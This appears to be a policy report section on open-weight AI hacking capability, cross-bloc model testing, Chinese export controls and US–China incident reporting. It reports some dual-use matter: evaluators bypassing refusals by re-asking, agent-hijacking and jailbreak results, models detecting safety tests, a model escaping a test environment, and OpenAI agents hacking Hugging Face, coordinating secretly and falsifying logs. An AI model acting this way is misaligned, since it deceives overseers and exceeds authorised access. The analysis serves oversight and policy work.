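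In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark argues that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies control access to their models, and that powerful open models make that assumption false. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. AISI, which has no such interest, makes the same technical point.

Separating chips and data centres does not close this route between the blocs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

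A released attack tool can cause a catastrophe only if someone uses it and the target's defences fail. Hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike that Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg. These were serious crimes, but they fell far short of mass deaths or the collapse of infrastructure. Defenders can use open models too. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says these models help organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

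The formula also overstates the risk from later releases. Once one developer has published a model with a given level of hacking ability, a second model of the same strength adds much less risk. The number of developers mainly affects how soon the first such release comes.

### How long defenders have

In July, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. During that delay, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar tool without safeguards. The July estimate rests on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu (Z.AI) and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

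AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. The easiest needed some technical background and the hardest needed a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking, so it was probably more than seven months behind on this test. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it used fewer of these tests. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking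 skill or because it was bad at long plans. The networks had no active defenders, so the tests do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

The open models were cheap to use, and refusals were not much of an obstacle. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

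AISI says that the results allow no inference about how far open models trail in other capabilities, such as biology. The results also don't show whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 with two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A later open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was still well behind the newest closed models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models, because it did not try to get the most out of them.

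The delay may have grown since July. Zhipu's next flagship model was due in November but is late, and the new American limits on overseas computing could push it into 2027, according to sources in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind in general ability. These estimates don't measure hacking skill directly, but if hacking skill follows the same pattern, American chip controls are giving defenders more time.

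Chinese hospitals and power companies mostly cannot use the best American models, so they have less chance to prepare their defenses in that time. Self-spreading malware that took hold there could reach the rest of the world.

### Chinese restrictions in autumn 2026

In theory, a government that controls its developers can reduce the number of actors who decide independently whether to release a model. In the theoretical model, if seven companies decide separately, at least one releases a harmful AI model 70% of the time. If one ministry decides for all seven, this happens 16% of the time. Separate blocs with strong control over their developers could therefore be safer in this respect than an integrated market where each company decides for itself.

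Beijing had this power and had not used it by the summer. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in August that Chinese officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thought a growing cyber threat to China's own interests might change their minds. On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, along with possible limits on the foreign use of "world-leading" models. The proposal was still a draft in mid-November, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).

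Several Chinese companies became more cautious that autumn. Moonshot excluded material on cyber attacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. Tencent cut the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November and kept its weights private, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The Straits Times reported that smaller versions would follow (*Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*).

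The draft rules probably do not explain all of this. Moonshot announced its model eight days after the ministry published the draft, hardly enough time to change a large model's training. It may have known what was coming, or it may have decided for its own reasons. Z.AI had reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model and warned organisations about weaknesses before it released the weights in August. Alibaba had a commercial reason to keep its best model private, because it can charge for access. The House committee found that Chinese developers had already begun to make money from the users their free models had attracted.

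The precautions also reduced hacking skill only modestly. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3, so the precautions slowed the spread of hacking skill but did not stop it. Moonshot's figures had not been independently checked, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that outsiders could not test them until the company published the weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such material from training was a good compromise but "not perfect".

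Even so, these events suggest that fragmentation does not always help dangerous tools spread. Charles Li of TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in Asia, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees AI's hacking ability as a strategic asset that justifies tighter export controls. Rivalry gives a government a reason to keep such tools from foreigners, which makes them harder for criminals abroad to get. But an export ban does not stop the Chinese state from using the tools. Beijing also has reasons to allow releases, since open models win Chinese companies users and goodwill abroad.

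Restraint by one bloc also achieves little if the other releases what the first held back. The House committee wants the United States to build its own alternative to Chinese open models. If an American company published a model with the hacking skills that Moonshot had removed from its own, attackers everywhere could download it instead.

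## Testing AI models built in a rival bloc

A government whose safety depends partly on the least careful developer in a rival bloc needs to know what that developer's models can do and how easily someone could misuse them. Outside testing is the main way to find out. Separate AI stacks could make this testing harder, because testers often need the developer's help and the developer has good reasons to refuse a rival state.

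Fragmentation has so far affected testing unevenly. American and British institutes can examine Chinese models closely because Chinese companies publish the weights, while Chinese evaluators mostly have the same access to American models as customers. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments took steps that could reduce access for testers on both sides.

### What a tester can learn at each level of access

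The lowest level of access is the public interface, where the tester sends requests to a released model and reads the answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that filters and refusals can hide what the model is able to do, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics. If a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about making a nerve agent, the tester learns that the safeguards usually hold against those wordings, but not whether the model could answer correctly if someone got round them. The requests also run on the developer's servers, so a government that tests a rival's model this way may reveal its questions to the rival.

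Some interfaces also return the probability the model gave to each possible next word. A tester can then see that the model gave a correct answer a 10% chance, without asking the question dozens of times and counting the correct answers. Even this access can leak secrets, since researchers have used such probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and architecture.

Testers can do much more with a model when they can download its weights. The model runs on their machines, where the developer cannot watch the test, change the model or withdraw it. Testers can train away the model's refusals to see what it can do without them. They can also record its internal activity, which Charnock and colleagues say makes attempts to break its safeguards more effective than attempts that use only questions. But the weights come without the training data or the developer's test results. Foreign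 testers also usually get the weights on the same day as everyone else, so a bad result comes too late to stop the release.

Only the developer of a closed model can supply a version without safeguards, which lets testers tell whether the model can't do a task or just refuses to. Such access tends to be short. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that one developer let both CAISI and AISI test its models before release, and that the longest continuous access it gave any outside evaluator was between two and three weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and the evaluation company Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A malicious tester could use an unfiltered model to plan a real cyber attack, so lending one to a rival state is riskier for a developer than lending one to an ally.

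Testers can warn people before a release only if they can examine an unreleased checkpoint, a copy of the model that the developer saved during or after training. They also need time. Some evaluations run for more than 20 working days, which lets testers design new tests and repeat any that went wrong, but this can delay a launch. A rival that tested an unreleased model would also learn how far the developer had progressed.

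Reviewers can learn things from a developer's internal records that they can't learn by testing a finished model. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the American evaluation organisation METR, advises reviewers to study a developer's internal incidents and to ask whether training may have suppressed signs of worse behaviour. METR also wants reviewers to judge whether AI agents working inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them. It has evaluated models in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI. For a Chinese institute to do the same work, Anthropic would have to share its incident files with that institute, and DeepSeek would have to do the same for an American one.

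The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the first, evaluators can put questions to the model and read its answers, with minimal information about it. The second adds limited access to the model's internals and substantial information. The third gives full access to the model and comprehensive information, and is suggested for models that mark a step change in capability. Foreign testers of open Chinese models have close to the third level's access to the model but only the first level's information about it.

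### What American and British institutes found in Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI used downloaded weights to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The widest differences were in security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

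CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This gap matters less for skilled attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open model anyway. The hijacking result may matter more, because an honest user's own software could be used to harm them.

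Good tests do little for safety if nobody publishes the results. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce Department leaders hesitated, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department. Results also go out of date. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, it had found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

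This second evaluation produced the finding, mentioned earlier, that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of 285 difficult hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated from part of the set that V4 Pro would solve 32%. The published results cover ability and cost but not hijacking or jailbreaks, so they don't show whether DeepSeek had fixed its 2025 weaknesses.

Test results can also depend on the language used. In late 2025, CAISI checked how often Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The model did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English, and even less often in Spanish and Arabic. Censorship is not itself a catastrophic risk, but refusals of dangerous requests could also vary by language, and a foreign team that tested only in English would miss the difference.

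### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a separate assessment from the British institute, whose published work until 2026 had covered only American systems, according to Just Security.

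One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, passing a series of milestones. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32% overall and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the flaws, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

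The institutes also used "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had completed it six and seven times.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The number of steps each model reached and the results on the Chrome flaws are therefore better evidence of the gap between K3 and the American models.

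The institutes called their findings preliminary. They ran only a selected set of hacking tests because of K3's hosting setup, and K3's overall hacking score is based on one benchmark. K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms on the simulated network. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

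The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. Neither institute could delay the release of the weights, so the early result mainly gave defenders a few days' notice. The American firm Frontier Security said K3 also escaped from a test environment that the British institute had developed (The Standard, *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*).

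Neither the K3 test nor the V4 Pro evaluation measured how much the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Good results on hacking or mathematics are very weak evidence about that danger, where a single failure is enough to cause harm.

### What Chinese evaluators can see of American models

Chinese organisations test American models. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, launched a platform in 2025 that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It rates them on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Its findings appear in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

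Concordia's results agree with CAISI's that American safeguards are stronger. Concordia ran a benchmark of 31 jailbreak methods in which a higher score means stronger safeguards. Only 40% of the models scored above 80, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. The agreement makes both results more believable because the two organisations used different tests and Concordia had no patriotic motive for favouring American models.

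Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones for seven kinds of danger. In July 2025 the laboratory reported that no model it tested had crossed a red line. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were in the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming. An update with the same title added 17 harder hacking scenarios in February 2026.

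These efforts complicate the claim in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that Chinese developers neither test rigorously nor publish much documentation. Z.AI's staff also wrote a risk framework for open models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), with Concordia, Tse, Galeev and colleagues. The framework states intentions, though, and an outsider would need internal records to see whether the company follows it.

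Chinese evaluators have a much harder time testing closed American models, the best of which are largely unavailable in China. Without the developer's agreement, an evaluator cannot remove the safeguards, look inside the model or test it before release. The most dangerous models are the hardest to get access to. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work, because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

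Even customer access can disappear. The US Commerce Department issued an order on 12 June that led Anthropic to switch off two models, including Fable 5, for all its customers, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. An independent tester in London who relied on an ordinary account would have lost access to both models, as would one in Shanghai.

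Testers who use a model through its developer's interface depend on the developer's government as well as the developer. Their findings are hard to check because an independent team can repeat a test only if the same model stays available. A team that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could repeat its tests whatever Beijing or Zhipu decided later.

### China's draft controls on exporting models

Beijing may now restrict the access that foreign testers have relied on. The proposal of 16 October, which included the ban on exporting tools for attacking critical infrastructure, would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence (China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology, Announcement No. 48, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI. Of these, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to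 the Chinese law firm JT&N (2026).

The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, explains each.

The first condition is training with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the calculations a computer performs. By 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached this, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth as many. The second is a size of at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese companies short of computing power often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each task, so the second condition covers models that the first does not.

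The third condition is a top-ten world ranking for overall performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. Both Chinese and foreign rankings count, and the draft does not name the bodies that produce them. A foreign institute that published a favorable result could therefore help bring a Chinese model under the licensing rule.

The core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints, source code and training methods. Separate rules based on training data would ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and require a licence for most models trained on "important data", a broader category of sensitive information. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) described the size limit as applying to models trained on important data, but JT&N and the American law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control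 Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), treat size and data as separate grounds for control.

The licence requirement depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) published the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters on how this would work. The table applies those answers to a foreign tester who wants to examine a model above one of the thresholds.

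| How the tester reaches the model | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sends requests to a model the developer hosts | No licence needed |
| Downloads weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Downloads a new open-weight release | Developer needs a licence, with near-immediate approval promised |
| Uses a copy on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Developer needs a licence, which may be automatic |
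| Receives a private copy before release | Developer needs a licence, which may be automatic for joint research |

The last row is an inference from the ministry's general test, since its answers do not cover safety institutes. It matters because foreign testers could get an early warning only by receiving a private copy before release.

The rules are not final. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Akin still described the catalogue changes as proposals on 20 November. But one part has been in force since 16 October. It requires companies to register before they export any of the listed technologies, and it applies even to exports they had started but not finished. The requirement covers licensing weights to a foreign user, selling control of a Chinese company to a foreign owner, and any other cases the ministry specifies.

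ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue with such a requirement, and thinks Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which may mean open-weight releases.

If the final rules led Chinese companies to keep their best weights private, foreign institutes could no longer run the kind of test that CAISI ran on V4 Pro. They could still send questions to the hosted model, but they could not remove its safeguards, study its internal workings or keep a copy for later. They would be in much the same position as Chinese evaluators of Claude or GPT.

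That outcome is far from certain. The ministry says that it wants to encourage open source and that approval would come almost as soon as a company filed. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, whom Shivam cites from the South China Morning Post, found it unclear what this would mean in practice. Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons before any rule requires it, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

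The draft could also cause the same haste that people fear from competition between blocs. Weights that companies publish before the controls take effect will be in the public domain, so a company with a large model nearly ready has a reason to release it early, and cutting back on testing is an obvious way to save time.

Closing the weights would probably lower the risk of misuse by criminals abroad, even after accounting for the lost tests. But foreign governments would know less about what the developer's own staff and the Chinese state could do with the model, and about faults that might lead to an accident. They could recover some of that knowledge only through agreed access.

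### Why rivals hesitate to open their models

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four risks for countries that cooperate on testing. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, because some safety methods also improve performance. It might help a rival more than one's own country. It might expose national secrets. It might also give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

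Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons are especially awkward. To judge the model's answers, the tester needs to know the correct ones, so the answer key is itself dangerous. Telling a rival that its model gives useful help with a particular step also confirms that the step matters. Hacking tests have a similar problem if they rely on unpatched software flaws.

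Companies also worry about their trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. An American company that suspects Chinese rivals of copying its models through distillation has even more reason to refuse a Chinese evaluator deep access.

The way governments talk about testing makes this worse. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said relying on foreign AI was dangerous. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes using test results as the basis for legal restrictions on Chinese models, and also calls for the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers. The article makes a fair case that restrictions based on published evidence are better than arbitrary bans, but a Chinese company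 that expects its test results to be used this way has little reason to give CAISI an early copy of its next model.

A test that ranks countries may also encourage haste, if the race models are right. Results about weak safeguards are less likely to do so, and developers can use them to fix problems. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governments should ask what the models can do before asking whether the United States or China is ahead. CAISI's reports on Chinese models address both questions, but they often start with which country is ahead.

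Some models recognise that they are in a test and behave differently, which would make testing difficult even between friendly blocs. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, placed models in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its answers in 60% of cases, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 in 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, nearly 80%, so the behaviour is not unique to Chinese models.

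A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model behaves badly in a share q of real situations, recognises a share a of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Testers will see bad behaviour in only (1 − a) × q of their tests. If q is 10% for both Kimi K2.6 and Claude, testers would see bad behaviour in 4% of tests at Kimi K2.6's recognition rate and about 2% at Claude's, so Claude would look about twice as safe without being any safer. The true distortion is probably smaller, because real models are unlikely to behave perfectly in every test they recognise. The recognition rates also come from one kind of scenario.

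Deeper access helps testers a little. Neo Research could see from V4 Pro's written reasoning that the model had identified the scenario as fictional, although its behaviour did not consistently change. A tester who sees only final answers would not have this evidence.

### Testing without giving secrets away

Rivals can reduce these risks by controlling how the tester reaches the model. Under structured access, the developer keeps the weights and the tester uses an interface that allows some of the deeper tests, such as measuring the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire, records of everything the tester does, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them. Other industries already use such measures. Newer tools, such as secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer that keep data hidden even while it is in use), could let a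 tester test a private model with private questions. These tools are not yet efficient enough for very large computations, and both parties must be online at the same time.

Bucknall and colleagues draw an example from arms control, the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with agreed sensors. The country being observed may inspect the aircraft first or provide its own. In an AI version, the developer might supply the computers and the foreign institute the tests, after both had inspected the equipment. But an agreed set of AI tests, unlike the aircraft's sensors, loses value once the developer has seen it, because the developer can train its next model on the questions.

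Methods are easier to share than models, since rivals can adopt a common protocol without seeing each other's models. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals are best placed to work together on common protocols for safety work and on research into verification, which includes checks on the computing power used in training. During the Cold War the United States went further and gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. The designs were simple enough to explain without giving away other weapons secrets. Better ways to stop a model breaking out of its test environment might be suitable to share today, since models from both blocs have done so.

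Scientists in rival blocs already cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues cite data showing that China was the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers from 2017 to 2022. This cooperation can improve the tests, but academics cannot give testers access to a company's unreleased models.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main forum for government testers. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026). China is not a member.

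In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers tests that a computer runs and scores without a person judging each answer, often using another language model as the marker, as Australia's Department of Industry explains in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The guidance is public, so Shanghai AI Lab could follow it without joining the network. If CAISI and a Chinese institute used the same method with separate sets of private questions, their results would be easier to compare and developers would find it harder to train for the test.

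The network has also tried common tests. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, and institutes from several other members joined, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. A Chinese partner would be valuable in work like this because Kimi K2 Thinking behaved so differently in Chinese and English. The members agree that they should test whole AI systems, including the tools a model can use, but UK AISI says they have not settled how.

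Some proposals would make testing more partisan. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests regular joint assessments among close partners and would bring in evaluators from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. That would spread the work and make the results harder for Beijing to dismiss as American protectionism. But their government's rivals would still be testing Chinese developers' models, and the developers would have no more reason than they do now to provide an early copy.

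A neutral tester might do better. Singapore is a plausible home for one, since it already belongs to the network and Neo Research has tested both Chinese and American models there. A tester trusted by both sides could examine each side's models and report only whether they passed an agreed threshold. Each developer would still have to hand over unreleased versions, and each government would have to allow it. Under the Chinese draft, sending a copy to Singapore could require a licence, as sending one to Washington would. The American order to Anthropic applied to foreign access in general, so it would not automatically exempt a neutral country either.

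Washington and Beijing plan to exchange testing practices, which is the easiest of these steps because neither has to reveal a model. The exchange would help each government test its own companies' models better, but testers would still need access to the other side's models to check its claims.

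## Telling a rival bloc about AI incidents and near misses

Testing misses some faults, which come to light only when a system does something nobody intended. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorisation, and a near miss is one in which it almost does. If a bloc promptly tells a rival about either, the rival's developers can check their own systems for the same fault, and its government is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

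For a warning to work, a developer must notice the incident and report it to its own government, officials there must judge it serious enough to pass on, and the rival bloc must believe the warning and act on it. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success (an invented figure), independently of the others, a warning would work 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. Rivalry between blocs matters most at the last two steps. Even if those never failed, warnings would work only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time, because the first three steps, which take place inside one country, could still fail.

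### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking ability, agents that should have been isolated broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). No reporting law or hotline could have produced a warning in the nine days after the attack began, because the only company able to give one did not know it had anything to report.

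METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Developers rely on logs to find out what their agents have done, which is the first step of the chain, and falsified logs can prevent that.

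The second incident involved an ally. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal that held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Australian government did not learn of it for weeks, although Australia shares intelligence with the United States and belongs to the same network of AI testing institutes.

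OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the first case, and a friendly government got the news late in the second. Hostility between blocs cannot explain either delay, and a single integrated AI market would have had both problems. But a company or government that takes weeks to tell an ally is unlikely to tell a rival sooner, so separation could add to existing delays.

Public disclosure can avoid some of these obstacles. Anyone in Beijing could read Hugging Face's July notice and the reports OpenAI and METR published on 26 August. Disclosure works when the victim notices the incident and chooses to speak. It is much less useful when the harm is still spreading, or when the victim is a power company or a ministry that would rather keep quiet.

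### Who must report to their own government

A government can only tell a rival about AI incidents it knows of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. Several places have parts of such a system.

| Place | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
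|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| California | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
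| China | Operators of computer networks | Cyber security incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. Two of California's four categories of incident, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone is killed or injured. The third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

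Nobody was reported hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last category could apply. It plausibly does, because the agents falsified logs during a test of hacking, not of deception. OpenAI's lawyers could still have argued about whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The Medicare breach fits less well. If an agent enters a website without permission but doesn't deceive its developer, the incident may not be reportable under the California law.

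European rules have a different gap. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. But the AI Act's duties apply to models offered on the European market, and companies often find their worst surprises in models they have not released. It is debatable how far the duty covers a model that a San Francisco laboratory is still testing.

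China's reporting deadlines are by far the shortest. The Cyberspace Administration's incident reporting rules, in force since November 2025, focus on the damaged network. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a Canadian hospital's network, the rules may therefore not require the developer to tell anyone. A 2021 regulation requires companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days and forbids anyone to give details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese engineer who found that an agent had escaped through such a flaw could break the law by warning most foreign colleagues directly.

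Reports can also go to offices outside the US–China channel. California's go to the state's emergency services agency, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. European reports go to the AI Office in Brussels, and the EU is not a party to the channel. Triolo's point applies most strongly to Washington, which has agreed to exchange warnings with Beijing even though AI companies have no general federal duty to supply them.

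Fear of blame is another reason to stay silent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Hugging Face attack was "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Holding companies liable gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to conceal those that no outsider has noticed. US aviation regulators partly reduce this problem by letting pilots report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate them. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not extend to crimes or accidents.

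### Which incidents are serious enough

Officials who receive a report then have to decide whether to tell a rival, and experts differ on which incidents the US–China channel would cover. Triolo would expect a notification when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

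Triolo's rule would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face or the Medicare portal if it crossed between the two countries, but Chan's probably would not, since neither intrusion is known to have stopped an essential service. Chan's rule would keep the line free for emergencies, but warnings would come only after the harm they are supposed to prevent. Triolo's rule could lead to a very large number of messages as companies put more agents to work online.

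Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident. These examples have little in common, which Mengesha (2026) argues is typical of AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nuclear regulators share a standard scale for incidents, so they don't have to argue about definitions in an emergency. AI harms lack such clear boundaries. For instance, a cyber attack may disable a biological laboratory's safety systems, or a model may copy itself out of a company's network and then do nothing further.

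The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks avoid some of this difficulty by not requiring a diagnosis. A government must notify the organisation within 24 hours if an event meets any two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

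The questions in an AI version could be whether the system caused serious harm or easily could have, whether its behaviour surprised the developer, whether it reached networks in another country, and whether it might still be running. The Medicare breach would meet the test just by surprising the developer and reaching foreign networks, so nobody would have to decide whether it was a cyber attack, a privacy breach or a software fault.

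Such a rule would also catch trivial events, causing false alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms reduce trust in a system and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, suggested to VOA one way to sort messages by urgency. The two leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, while technical staff could handle an agent that had accidentally accessed a retailer's website.

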